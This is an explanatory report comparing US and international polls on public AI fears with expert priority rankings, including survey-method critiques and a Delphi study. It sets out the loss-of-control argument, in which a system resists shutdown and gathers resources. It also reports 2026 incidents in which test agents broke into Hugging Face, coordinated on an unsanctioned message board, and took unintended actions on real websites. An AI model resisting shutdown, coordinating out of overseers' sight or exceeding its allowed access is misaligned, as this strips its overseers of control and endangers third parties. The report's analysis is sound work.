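# Public Worries About AI and the Priorities of Safety Researchers: How to Compare Them and What the Gap Does to Policy

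## What is being compared, and why it matters for policy

In polls about artificial intelligence (AI), members of the public tend to worry about jobs, children, false information and people using AI to do harm. Many researchers who work on the safety of advanced AI worry most about harm on the scale of mass deaths, or AI systems that nobody can stop.

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) draws on a 2025 survey of about 10,000 people in five countries, in which 57% said that AI's effect on jobs concerned them. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports 2025 responses from 272 AI experts who were asked to pick their top three concerns from a list of 24 risks. The most common choice was weapons and cyberattacks, at 26.8%. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the public could express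 concern about any number of things while the experts were limited to three. The Pew Research Center provides a fairer comparison because it has put the same questions to the American public and to AI experts.

The gap matters because politicians give their time to what voters care about. Trippenbach and colleagues point out that when voters rank an issue low, officials, lobbyists and institutions mostly settle it among themselves. Much of the argument about severe risk concerns frontier rules, which are legal duties on the developers of the most capable AI models, such as safety testing, incident reporting or independent audit. The gap does little damage if a parent's worry about chatbots turns into support for frontier rules, but people who fear a catastrophe gain very little if it leads only to a law on chatbots. A coalition against the AI industry is also uncertain. Understanding AI's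 *Bernie Sanders has a plan to stop the AI industry* describes how labor groups, child safety advocates, opponents of data centers and people who fear extinction all oppose the industry but disagree about the threat and the remedy.

### The kinds of harm

Everyday harm is harm from AI that people already experience, or expect to experience soon, in their own lives. In Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, Alex Hanna and Emily Bender give the example of employers who lay off staff from stable jobs, then rehire them at lower pay to correct the output of the system that replaced them.

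Misuse means people deliberately using AI to do harm. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) describes a demonstration in which researchers used an AI system built for designing medicines to generate thousands of potential chemical warfare agents. Someone who did this in order to make and release such an agent would be misusing AI.

Loss of control means that AI systems act against the intentions of the people responsible for them, and those people cannot correct or stop them. Suppose a company gives a very capable system a goal, realizes it specified the goal badly, and tries to switch the system off. A system that is off cannot reach its goal, so almost any goal gives it a reason to prevent the shutdown, and also to acquire money or computing power. The rest of the argument, as Swoboda and colleagues set it out, is that the company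 will fail to stop the system if it has become far better than people at planning and persuasion.

Catastrophic risk is the chance of harm on the scale of mass deaths or the breakdown of a society, for instance a pandemic caused by a pathogen designed with AI that kills several million people. The threshold varies widely between studies. Saeri and colleagues set it at more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial loss, or similarly serious damage to things like democratic norms. They note that an earlier forecasting tournament used a threshold of 800 million deaths. An expert could, without contradiction, call a catastrophe likely under the first definition and close to impossible under the second.

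Existential risk is the chance that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. On this definition, the pandemic would qualify if it left no survivors, and a dictatorship that used AI to stay in power forever would also qualify. Swoboda and colleagues prefer to reserve the term for extinction, because most of the debate is about that. They also complain, with some justification, that both advocates and critics use "catastrophic" and "existential" interchangeably.

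These labels overlap because they describe different aspects of a harm. "Everyday" describes how close a harm is to people's lives, "misuse" and "loss of control" describe its cause, and "catastrophic" and "existential" describe its size. A scam call in a cloned voice is both misuse and an everyday harm. Categories can also overlap within a single study. Saeri and colleagues list weapons and cyberattacks separately from dangerous AI capabilities, but concede that an AI system helping someone make a bioweapon plausibly belongs under both.

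Mass unemployment is the case that matters most for comparing the public with experts. It is an everyday harm to the people who lose their jobs, but it could also pass the $100 billion threshold without killing anyone, since that sum is roughly a third of one percent of annual US output. Some writers on AI safety also see a threat to ordinary people's power, which rests partly on their ability to withhold the work, spending and consent that states and companies need. If AI replaces their work, that leverage weakens, perhaps permanently. These writers call this gradual disempowerment, and Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* presents it as an extension of the worry about jobs. A poll respondent who ticks "jobs" is probably thinking of a layoff rather than the end of popular government, but nobody can confirm that from the answer alone.

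### Three groups, often treated as two

Public debate usually contrasts "the public" with "the experts." The general public is the adult population that pollsters sample. An AI expert is anyone a study counts as an expert because of their work or research on AI, whatever they think of its risks. The term covers both Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google to speak freely about AI's dangers, and Melanie Mitchell, who has called the idea of AI systems escaping control and destroying humanity "very unlikely and speculative." A safety researcher is an AI expert who works to prevent severe harm from advanced AI systems.

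Merging the last two groups is misleading because it presents the priorities of one specialty as those of a whole profession. Safety researchers have thought about loss of control for longer than most, but they also found the danger convincing enough to build a career on it. Their agreement with one another is therefore weaker evidence of that danger than the same agreement would be among experts who had come to the subject by chance.

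Researchers disagree about what counts as AI safety. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue that the field should include all research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI, including work on biased algorithms, privacy and misinformation. They concede that people in the field often treat such work as marginal. Under their definition, many safety researchers would put everyday harm first, and the gap would narrow without anyone changing their mind. The narrower definition follows common usage and does not imply that bias matters less.

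### Five things a survey can measure

Concern is how worried a person says they are when asked about a named risk. Estimated likelihood is how probable they think the harm is, and estimated severity is how bad they think it would be. Salience is how high they rank an issue among all the political issues that matter to them. Support for a measure is whether they favor a particular law or policy.

One person can score high on some of these and low on others without being inconsistent. A nurse might think that human extinction would be the worst thing that could happen, but put the chance of AI causing it at one in a thousand. She seldom thinks about the risk and votes on the cost of housing, but she would still like the government to test powerful AI models before their release. Her estimate of severity and her support for testing are high, while her concern, her estimate of likelihood and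 the salience of AI to her are low. Depending on which of her answers they quoted, a campaigner could claim that the public wants action and an industry lobbyist could claim that it does not care.

Experts' answers also depend on what they are asked. Saeri and colleagues ran a Delphi study, a survey in several anonymous rounds in which experts see one another's reasons and may revise their answers. Their panel placed overreliance on AI much higher when choosing top concerns than when rating severity, perhaps partly because experts rated severity only for risks in their own field but chose concerns from the whole list. Results also depend heavily on how a pollster frames the question, as GovAI's *What does the public think about AI* warns. If a study compares the public's concern with experts' estimates of likelihood, some of the gap it finds will come from comparing two different quantities.

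### Four claims about the gap

#### Distraction

The distraction hypothesis is the claim that attention to existential risk reduces attention to everyday harm. Hanna and Bender argue that warnings of extinction direct regulators toward imaginary scenarios while companies go on causing wrongful arrests and wage theft. Nature's 2023 editorial *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today* argues that talk of an all-powerful machine makes governments race to own one, which brings in investment and weakens the case for regulation. Such talk, it adds, also lets a narrow circle of executives and technologists dominate the discussion. Bender repeated the charge of distraction in 2026, according to Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says*.

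Hanna and Bender also think the danger of extinction is a fantasy, but the hypothesis does not depend on that. Legislators have limited time, and extinction risk could take it up whether or not the danger is real.

Swoboda and colleagues break the hypothesis into steps. For each supposed effect, they ask whether it happens, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it takes anything away from efforts to address present harms. They find the hypothesis weakest on causation. The success of ChatGPT adequately explains the rush of investment. California's governor signed bills against deepfakes but vetoed the one aimed at catastrophic risk, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that politicians are neglecting present harms. Swoboda and colleagues judge the hypothesis largely unsupported, though they allow that some trade-offs are real. One coauthor works for the Future of Life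 Institute, which issued the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI development, so independent evidence would be useful.

An experiment would support the hypothesis if people who read about extinction became less concerned about bias or job loss. So would a record of lawmakers dropping bills on everyday harm to make room for other bills. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran such an experiment in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* and found no such loss of concern. Their experiment tested readers, so it cannot show how legislatures spend their time.

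#### Carry-over

Carry-over is the claim that worry about everyday harm raises support for measures against catastrophic risk. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that AI ranks low among voters' priorities, which leaves industry lobbyists unopposed, and that worries about jobs and children could change this. They compare it to the way air quality, biodiversity and energy security, once separate causes, came together as "the environment." The resulting laws could address more than the worries that prompted them. After a teenager's suicide following conversations with a chatbot, a legislature might require safety testing before release, independent audits and protection for whistleblowers, all of which would also help against a catastrophe.

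Data centers may mobilize more people than AI safety does. The essay *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* contrasts sparsely attended AI safety protests with town halls on data centers that had to move outdoors to fit everyone in.

The claim needs evidence from both public opinion and legislation, because a shift in opinion does not guarantee a change in law. Supporters would have to show that raising someone's worry about jobs also raises their support for frontier rules. A correlation would not be enough, because it could reflect a general dislike of technology companies. They would also have to find laws that began with an everyday harm and ended up binding the developers of the most capable models. If experiments show no increase in support, or the laws stop at age limits, that would count against the claim. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that the route they describe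 is not automatic.

#### Substitution

Substitution is the claim that laws on everyday harm satisfy the public demand for action and leave catastrophic risk unregulated. The commentator Anton Leicht comes closest to making this claim in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*. He argues that many policies can satisfy public demand for AI regulation without making severe harm less likely. A politician who needs to show results will choose among them by what is popular and easy to pass.

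Leicht argues that voters would struggle to tell which AI policies make a difference, because nobody can observe a fall in the risk of extinction. Road safety campaigners, by contrast, can count deaths, so they can tell when seat belts have achieved what they can and speed limits should come next. The useful AI safety measures also keep changing with the technology, while a mass movement tends to hold on to its old demands or drift toward related causes such as inequality and the environment. However, Leicht is criticizing an organized safety movement, and he favors narrow groups that campaign on work, copyright or young people. His argument is more against careless coalition-building than against public worry itself.

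The telling evidence would come after a law on everyday harm passes. If support for frontier rules then drops, or legislators cite the new law as a reason to do nothing more, substitution would look more likely. It would look less likely if the same legislatures go on to pass frontier rules. Substitution and carry-over can also happen together. For example, worry about jobs could raise support for frontier rules in polls while the bills that reach a vote deal only with chatbots.

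#### Telling people directly

Other advocates think the public should hear about existential risk in plain words. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues in MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025) that listeners take their cue from the speaker, so an advocate who sounds embarrassed by the danger teaches them to dismiss it. He adds that they also notice when a proposed remedy doesn't match the danger described. His example is SB 1047, the California bill on catastrophic risk that the governor vetoed. By Soares's account, it more or less asked companies for annual safety reports, and politicians thought such a mild request was an attempt by established firms to shut out competitors. A friend of his who helped draft the bill concluded instead that a milder one might have become law. Soares grants that the episode doesn't show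 which of them is right.

His better evidence is the reception of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the blunt book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. They approached about seven national security professionals, and five praised it strongly. That is encouraging for him, but the response of a few prominent people to a whole book is weak evidence of how a voter would react to one sentence on the news.

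This dispute depends on why the public ranks existential risk low. Andrea Miotti, who runs the advocacy group ControlAI, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that there is a "massive awareness gap." If he is right, information should close it. Trippenbach and colleagues think the obstacle is psychological: people turn away from reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and struggle to engage with a danger unlike anything in their own lives. They admit that they infer all this from research in other fields. An experiment could distinguish between the two views by giving one randomly assigned group a frank account of existential risk and another an account of everyday harm, then asking both some weeks later which laws they support and how high they rank AI among their political priorities.

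## How to read polls about what people fear from AI

Pollsters usually measure fear of AI by asking people to rate every item on a list, choose between two dangers, or pick their biggest worry. The same person can seem frightened when rating a list but unbothered when allowed to name only one worry, so a percentage means little unless the reader knows how the pollster asked the question.

### Rating every item on a list

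YouGov (2026) surveyed 1,099 US citizens between March 31 and April 2, 2026, about 15 possible effects of AI. Each person rated a random ten of them from "very concerned" to "not concerned at all." Deepfakes (realistic fake videos and recordings) ranked first, with 63% very concerned and 18% somewhat concerned. The reinforcement of societal biases ranked last, though 65% were still very or somewhat concerned about it.

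A list like this measures concern about each item separately. People can worry more about weapons without worrying less about privacy, so nearly every item gets a majority. The order of the items is more informative than the percentages, but it depends on which answers are counted. Political propaganda ranks third if only the "very concerned" count. Adding the "somewhat concerned" drops it to a tie for tenth and moves the replacement of jobs from eleventh to eighth. Roughly 730 people rated each item, so gaps of two or three points mean very little either way.

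Some people also tend to agree with whatever a pollster suggests. CBS News (2026) asked 2,064 adults in May whether AI companies were trying to do each of four things. Majorities said yes to all four: replacing human workers (78%), gaining power for themselves (78%), advancing science and medicine (71%) and making tasks easier (68%). Nearly half, at least, must have said yes to both power and science. Those answers are consistent, since a company can want both power and better medicine. But a pollster who had asked only about replacing workers and gaining power would have reported a much gloomier public.

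When a poll asks people to rate a list of concerns, whoever writes the list decides which concerns can appear in the ranking. In *What's scaring people about AI?*, a study for the website Clearer Thinking, Travis M. had 403 Americans rate 16 concerns in October 2025. The list had no entry for data centers, the environment or children seeing unsuitable content, so none of these could come first, however much participants worried about them.

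Each participant also read a description of a concern before rating it. The description of superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people at everything, closed with a warning about the end of all life on earth. Participants were no more concerned about AI when they answered the study's general questions again at the end, though such passages might be expected to frighten people into giving higher ratings.

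### Choosing between two dangers

A forced choice stops people from rating everything as worrying. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a poll released on September 30, asked Americans whether they were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity or about harm to humanity from autonomous AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own. Humans were the greater concern for 52% of respondents, and agents for 33%. Another 2% volunteered that there would be no harm to humanity, and 12% gave no opinion.

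Misuse therefore worries more people than loss of control does, but the question doesn't measure how much either one worries them. The 52% includes people who worry a great deal about both, and slightly more about terrorists, as well as people who think rogue agents are science fiction. In the same month, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported that most Americans worry about AI models acting on their own to harm people, so Quinnipiac's 33% is not the share of Americans who fear loss of control. The choice is also somewhat artificial, because a person could set an agent on a target and then lose control of it.

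Questions about whether AI does more harm or more good also force a choice, unless the pollster offers a middle answer. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) offered one, and 52% said AI does equal amounts of harm and good, while 39% said more harm and 9% said more good. In March, Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked about people's daily lives and offered only the two sides, and 55% said more harm and 34% said more good. Quinnipiac's respondents look both more hostile to AI and more enthusiastic about it than Gallup's. The share of negative answers depends heavily on the options, but negative views outnumbered positive ones in all five surveys that Roser (2026) compared in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*.

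Including a "not sure" option can also change a poll's results. In its spring survey, YouGov asked whether AI would increase or decrease the number of jobs in the United States, and 64% expected a decrease, 7% an increase and 11% no effect, while 18% were not sure. YouGov asked nearly the same question in its May poll for CBS News, but without a "not sure" option, and 65% expected a decrease, 18% an increase and 17% no effect. If the two samples are comparable, removing the option mostly raised the shares expecting an increase or no effect. The share expecting job losses hardly changed, which makes it one of the more robust findings in this field.

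Polls that campaigners commission need extra care. AIPI (2026), a June poll from the AI Policy Institute, which favors stricter rules for AI, includes a question about government testing of advanced models before release. Before answering, people learn that the tests would look at whether a model could help with cyberattacks, bioweapons or nuclear attacks. That description may be fair, but people who had never connected AI with nuclear attacks will now have the link in mind. The answers are useful evidence of what people think once they have heard of these dangers, but they don't show whether people were already worried about them.

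### Picking the biggest worry

Asking people to pick their biggest worry, or their top few, measures priority. Someone who fears nuclear war, climate change, a pandemic and AI could rate all four as very worrying, but she must leave one out if she may name only three. In April 2023 YouGov asked people to rate possible causes of human extinction. Nearly half were concerned about AI, and at least four other causes worried more people. If YouGov had let them name only three, AI might have looked like a minor worry.

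Asking people for their single top worry also understates any worry that the pollster has split in two. YouGov's list of 15 has separate entries for deepfakes and propaganda. If YouGov had asked for a single top worry, people who mainly fear false information would have divided their answers between those two entries, and jobs, which has only one, might have ranked above both. Merging the two entries could easily reverse that order.

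Concern about AI looks even smaller when voters rank it against every other political issue. In *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, Jain (2026) reports that 27% of voters thought extinction from AI was likely, while 6% put AI among their top two issues.

### What Americans worry about now

Most Americans expect AI to reduce the number of jobs. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) surveyed 3,488 adults on June 22–28, 2026, and 71% expected fewer jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024. In May, Gallup found that 79% expected fewer jobs within ten years, up from 73% in 2025. Quinnipiac University found a rise from 56% in April 2025 to 70% in March 2026. Oddly, Gallup's figure is higher than Pew's even though Gallup asked about a shorter period. But all three pollsters found a rise using different questions, so the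 rise is probably real.

These figures are estimates of likelihood, though, and many people who expect job losses do not expect to lose their own job. Quinnipiac University found only 30% of employed Americans concerned that AI might make their job obsolete, up from 21% a year earlier. YouGov found 36% of workers concerned about losing their job or having their hours or pay cut because of AI, and 2% of its whole sample said this had already happened to them. Travis M. found the same pattern for AI in general: 43% of participants worried more about society than about their own lives, and 2.4% worried more about themselves. Much of the concern about everyday harm is therefore about what will happen to other people.

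Privacy worries at least as many people as jobs do. *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks* (Balara, 2026) reports a Fox News poll of 1,001 registered voters, conducted April 17–20, in which 63% thought AI hurts people's privacy and 13% thought it helps. On job creation, 56% thought AI hurts and 21% thought it helps.

The highest figures for children and false information come from a survey about the effects of technology in general, not AI specifically. YouGov surveyed 2,177 citizens between February 18 and March 1, 2026, and found 84% concerned about misinformation, 83% about personal privacy and 79% about children's development. The 79% would include a parent who was thinking of phones or social media rather than AI.

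Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) measures fears about AI better because it asked about AI by name. Between June 16 and July 19, 1,320 adults said what impact they expected AI to have over the next ten years. Majorities expected a negative impact on privacy and data security (69%), children's safety online (61%), jobs (58%) and the accuracy of online news (51%). These figures are lower than YouGov's, perhaps partly because Annenberg let people answer that the good and bad effects would be equal.

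The study by Travis M. had the longest list of specific dangers. Misinformation came first, followed by scams and manipulation, and then by authoritarian control (governments or other powerful bodies using AI for surveillance and repression). Jobs came fourth and superintelligence thirteenth. The concerns from fourth to fifteenth place had very similar scores, and many of their margins of error overlapped, so the low rank of superintelligence doesn't show that the public has little interest in what safety researchers fear. Its average rating was above "somewhat concerned."

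Authoritarian control is hard to classify as an everyday harm, at least in the United States, and it would count as an existential risk if it became permanent. So one of the public's top three worries on this list is closer to safety researchers' concerns than the usual contrast between the two groups suggests. The exact ranking deserves little weight, though, because it comes from 403 participants on an online recruitment platform.

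### Why one poll finds 73% and another 41%

In Quinnipiac's September poll, 73% of Americans were concerned that AI could threaten human survival. In YouGov's late-winter survey, 41% were concerned that a technology would end the human race. A newspaper could report either figure as the share of Americans who fear extinction. YouGov's spring survey helps explain the difference because it named AI but kept the stronger wording about ending the human race.

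| Poll | Subject | Danger | Concerned | No view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, February–March 2026 | a technology | will cause the end of the human race | 41% | about 14% |
| YouGov, March–April 2026 | AI | will cause the end of the human race | 45% | 18% |
| Quinnipiac University, September 2026 | future AI systems | could potentially threaten human survival | 73% | about 2% |

Naming AI instead of "a technology" accounts for at most four points. Even that may be chance, since both YouGov surveys have margins of error of three to four points. Logically, the figure for AI should not be higher, because anyone who fears that AI will end the human race should also fear that a technology will.

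People without an opinion account for more of the difference between the two polls. Excluding the 18% of YouGov's respondents who had no opinion raises the 45% to about 54%, whereas almost everyone in Quinnipiac's poll gave an opinion.

The two polls also describe the danger differently. YouGov's wording is that AI "will cause" the end of the human race, while Roser gives Quinnipiac's as "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" Someone who puts the chance of extinction at one in a thousand can still agree that AI could potentially threaten survival, and a threat to survival may also stop well short of extinction.

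Both questions have another weakness. A comment on the forum post *Don’t worry, there’s still time to polarize it* points out that "how concerned are you about the possibility" is ambiguous. Respondents may say how worried they are, given how likely they think the event is, or they may say how concerning the event itself would be. Hardly anyone would say that human extinction isn't concerning.

The samples differ too. Quinnipiac University has live interviewers call random phone numbers, which gives it a probability sample, meaning that chance decides who gets a call. YouGov surveys an opt-in panel of people who chose to join, then weights the answers to match the population. Roser leaves opt-in polls out of his comparison because they can be badly wrong. In one of them, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth, while Pew found 3% when it asked a probability panel the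 same question. That opt-in poll exaggerated an extreme answer, but YouGov's figure is lower than Quinnipiac's, so the same fault is unlikely to explain the gap. The live interviewers might explain it, since some people may not like to tell a stranger that they are unconcerned about human survival.

Timing may also explain some of the gap, because Americans had heard several warnings about rogue AI agents by late September, but it cannot explain all of it. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 61% of liberals and 44% of conservatives were concerned about AI ending humanity in September 2026. Liberals and conservatives together made up 58% of adults in the sample that YouGov drew for CBS News in May. With the same mix in September, the share of all adults who were concerned could not have passed 72% even if everyone else was concerned, and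 it was surely much lower.

The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports a US poll from mid-September in which about two-thirds saw a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity. "Destroy" is a stronger word than "threaten," yet the result is close to Quinnipiac's. This suggests that the word "could" strongly affects the results, though the polls' shared date may also explain the similarity. To settle the question, a pollster would have to give each wording to a random half of the same sample.

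YouGov's 45% is the safer figure to compare with experts' views because the question behind it mentions both AI and the end of the human race. The 73% is better evidence that most Americans do not dismiss the danger outright.

### Whether the agent incidents changed opinion

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and about 700 had joined the attack. On October 9, Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that its model Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some belonging to US government agencies.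 These incidents are closer to loss of control than to everyday harms, so they are a fair test of whether news can shift public worries toward those of safety researchers.

A poll can show a change in opinion only if it asked a question in the same words before and after the news. Quinnipiac University asked one such question. In March, 55% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, and in September 53% did, which Quinnipiac calls "little changed." The March poll had a margin of error of 3.3 points, so a real shift of a few points could have gone unnoticed. The question is also poorly suited to measuring reactions to this kind of news, because a break-in at a platform for software developers gives most people no reason to change their minds about how AI will affect their daily lives. The September poll was also too early to capture reactions to Anthropic's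 report. Quinnipiac's questions about agents and human survival would be more revealing, but its March release has no equivalent questions.

YouGov has asked for longer about concern that AI could end the human race. In April 2023, 46% were concerned. YouGov (2025) reports 37% in March 2025 and 43% that June, and the figure was 45% in spring 2026. In September 2026, after the break-in, 61% of liberals were concerned, up from 42% in 2023, and 44% of conservatives, down from 45%. The 19-point rise among liberals is large, but the two readings are three years apart, and the national figure had already moved six points in three months of 2025 without a comparable incident. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), based on a poll from September 18–21, also points to growing worry, though that month's public warnings could have caused it as easily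 as the incidents.

The Annenberg Public Policy Center has the best design for this purpose because it interviewed 1,241 people in both of its 2026 waves. However, the second wave ended on July 19, before METR had published its account. Between the waves, the share expecting AI to have a negative impact on the country fell from 42% to 39%, well within the margin of error, while opposition to new data centers in people's own area rose from 49% to 61%. The panel can therefore detect a shift in opinion, and views on this local issue were already changing that spring and summer. A third wave with the same questions would be valuable.

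Gallup's May survey and Pew's June survey were also too early to catch an effect. Ipsos polled 2,545 adults on October 9–13, late enough to catch some, but one poll cannot show a change. Roser reports that 17% of respondents called AI "extremely bad" for society and 2% called it "extremely good."

On this evidence, the break-in did not change Americans' overall opinion of AI, though it may have increased liberals' fear of extinction. We still do not know whether it made people more afraid of losing control of AI, and it is too early to say anything about the effect of the October incidents.

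### Other countries

Nearly all these polls are American, and comparisons with other countries can mislead. In the five-country survey that Trippenbach and colleagues draw on, 57% were concerned about AI's effect on jobs. In YouGov's spring survey, 76% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned about AI replacing jobs. This gap doesn't show that Americans worry more, because the surveys differ in year, wording and answer options. Differences like these helped produce results of 73% and 41% within a single country.

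Trends are somewhat safer to interpret, because a pollster who repeats a question in one country keeps the wording and language constant. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* reports growing worry in September 2026, after a week of public warnings about AI. If those warnings raised concern, they did so in both Britain and the United States. But a rise in both countries does not show that Britons rank jobs, privacy and children in the same order as Americans, let alone that people in Asia or Africa do.

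### Age, sex and party

Young Americans used to be the least worried. The Pew Research Center found that in 2021, 31% of adults under 30 were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, compared with 43% of those 65 and over. By June 2026, the figures were 55% and 59%. Young adults are now more pessimistic than the oldest group about jobs. 73% of them expect fewer jobs, compared with 63% of the oldest.

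The age gap is wider for false information. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 63% of adults under 30 expected AI to make online news less accurate, compared with 43% of those 65 and over. Only 213 people in that survey were under 30, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Young adults are not unusually concerned about AI as a whole. In Quinnipiac University's March poll, 35% of Generation Z were very concerned about AI, compared with 39% of baby boomers, even though Generation Z was far more likely to expect job losses.

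Women worry more about AI than men do, although both make the same forecast about jobs. Quinnipiac University found 44% of women and 32% of men very concerned about AI. In the CBS News poll, 65% of women and 65% of men expected AI to reduce the number of jobs. Travis M. also found women more concerned, but only by about a quarter of a point on a scale from 0 to 4. Age, sex, politics, income and the other traits in that analysis together explained just 8% of the variation in how worried people were.

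The same study found no effect of political views on overall concern in October 2025. Larger polls from 2026 do find one, mostly in how strongly people feel. In March, Quinnipiac University found that 49% of Democrats and 28% of Republicans were very concerned about AI. Including those who were somewhat concerned narrows the gap, to 89% and 78%. In September, YouGov found that 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious.

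The parties have also changed places on trust. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* (2026) reports that in late 2024, 56% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans had confidence in AI to act in the public interest. By August 2026, it was 44% of Democrats and 56% of Republicans. The presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican in between, which may have contributed to the change. Overall confidence stayed at about 46% throughout, so the shift isn't visible in the national total. Quinnipiac's steady figures for harm and good could mask a similar shift.

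## How to find out what experts put first, and which experts

AI experts are harder to sample at random than the American public because there is no agreed definition of an expert and no register of them. Researchers have to choose a definition, find people who meet it, and hope that those who reply resemble those who don't.

The choice of experts affects the answer a great deal. A large panel of specialists in AI risk named their top concerns in 2025, and put weapons, cyberattacks and concentrated power ahead of AI systems pursuing their own goals. Safety researchers seem to disagree sharply with other AI experts about whether people could keep such systems under control, but the most direct comparison appears to include only seven safety researchers.

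### How a Delphi study works

In a committee, experts tend to defer to whoever is most senior or most confident. In a Delphi study, they exchange arguments anonymously over several rounds, so a good argument from a junior researcher carries as much weight as one from a professor. Someone who misreads a question in one round can correct the mistake in the next. If the experts end up agreeing, they have persuaded one another, though they may all still be wrong.

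Saeri and colleagues surveyed experts in three rounds, in September, October and November 2025. Experts gave ratings and could add reasons, and the whole panel saw both before the next round. Of the 272 experts who took part, 214 completed all three rounds.

In the comments on AI pursuing its own goals, for example, one expert predicted that by 2030 the leading models would complete engineering tasks of 40 to 80 hours on their own, and could therefore sustain sophisticated attacks on critical infrastructure. Another thought that AI has no goals of its own, so any harm would come from the human values built into a model.

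The list had 24 risks, from toxic content to a race between AI developers. For each risk, an expert divided 100 points among five levels of harm, according to how likely each level was by 2030. The scale defined the levels for ten kinds of harm, including damage to privacy and to democratic norms. Two of the ten are easy to put in numbers:

| Level | Deaths and injuries | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|
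| 1. Negligible | none, or minor injuries | under $10,000 |
| 2. Minor | moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million |
| 3. Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million |
| 4. Severe | mass casualties, up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion |
| 5. Catastrophic | more than 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more |

The average share of points on the top level is the panel's probability of a catastrophe, and mean severity is the average level, weighted by the points. An expert who is certain of severe harm gives a mean severity of 4 and a 0% chance of catastrophe, while one who splits the points equally between catastrophic and negligible harm gives a lower mean severity, 3, but a 50% chance of catastrophe.

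Experts did this exercise for two scenarios. In "business as usual", governments and organizations add no new measures against AI risks. In "pragmatic mitigations", they make a cost-effective effort to reduce those risks. The researchers deliberately left that effort vague, so one expert may have pictured mandatory testing and another a voluntary code. The difference between the scenarios therefore doesn't measure the effect of any particular policy.

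### What the panel put first

Under business as usual, the five risks with the highest mean severity were dangerous capabilities, competitive dynamics, weapons and cyberattacks, power centralization, and false information. Their order means little, since their scores range only from 3.44 to 3.49. "Dangerous capabilities" are AI systems' abilities such as deception or weapons design, whether the harm comes from misuse, an accident or the system's own aims. "Competitive dynamics" means a race in which developers or states release unsafe systems.

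The probabilities of catastrophe differ more. The table below gives them for those five risks and three others that matter when comparing experts with the public. Misalignment, which means AI systems acting against human goals or values, is the entry closest to loss of control.

| Risk | Catastrophe by 2030, business as usual | Catastrophe by 2030, with mitigation | Experts naming it a top concern |
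|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% | 21.6% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% | 26.8% |
| Power centralization | 18.0% | 11% | 23.5% |
| Misalignment | about 17% | 9% | outside the top five |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% | outside the top five |
| False information | 12.8% | 5–10% | outside the top five |
| Inequality and unemployment | over 10% | 11% | outside the top five |
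| Environmental harm | over 10% | 12% | outside the top five |

The half-point difference between dangerous capabilities and weapons is too small to rank one above the other, because the 95% confidence interval for weapons and cyberattacks alone runs from 15.1% to 27.5%.

Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) wrongly presented the five risks with the highest mean severity as the five most likely to cause a catastrophe. It included false information but left out misalignment (about 17%) and governance failure (about 14%), which experts thought more likely to cause a catastrophe. False information has a high mean severity because experts expect it to do a lot of harm below the catastrophic level. Axios also reported that the chances stayed above 10% with mitigation, but the chance for competitive dynamics fell to 7%.

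If governments and companies make a reasonable effort at mitigation, the panel still gives five risks a more than 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. Two of these (environmental harm, and inequality and unemployment) are not among the five most severe risks under business as usual. Misalignment drops to 9%, so the panel thinks AI would be slightly likelier to cause a catastrophe through inequality and lost jobs than through misalignment, though the two-point difference is too small to support a firm conclusion. One panelist argued that inequality is too deeply entrenched in economic and social systems for such an effort to remove it. Saeri and colleagues can't tell whether the risks that fell most are easier to reduce or simply started higher.

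When experts picked their top three concerns from the whole list, 26.8% included weapons and cyberattacks, more than any other risk. Power centralization followed with 23.5%, disinformation and influence with 22.1%, and loss of consensus reality and dangerous capabilities with 21.6% each. "Loss of consensus reality" means that personalized misinformation leaves people without a shared set of facts. If the experts had picked at random, every risk would have received 12.5%, so they chose even the top risk only about twice as often as they would have by chance.

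Misalignment was outside the top five, so at most 21.6% of the panel chose it, even though 46% claimed expertise in it. Many of those experts must have left it out of their top three. Some may have chosen dangerous capabilities instead, since that entry also covers harm from misaligned systems. Others may expect the danger to arrive after 2030.

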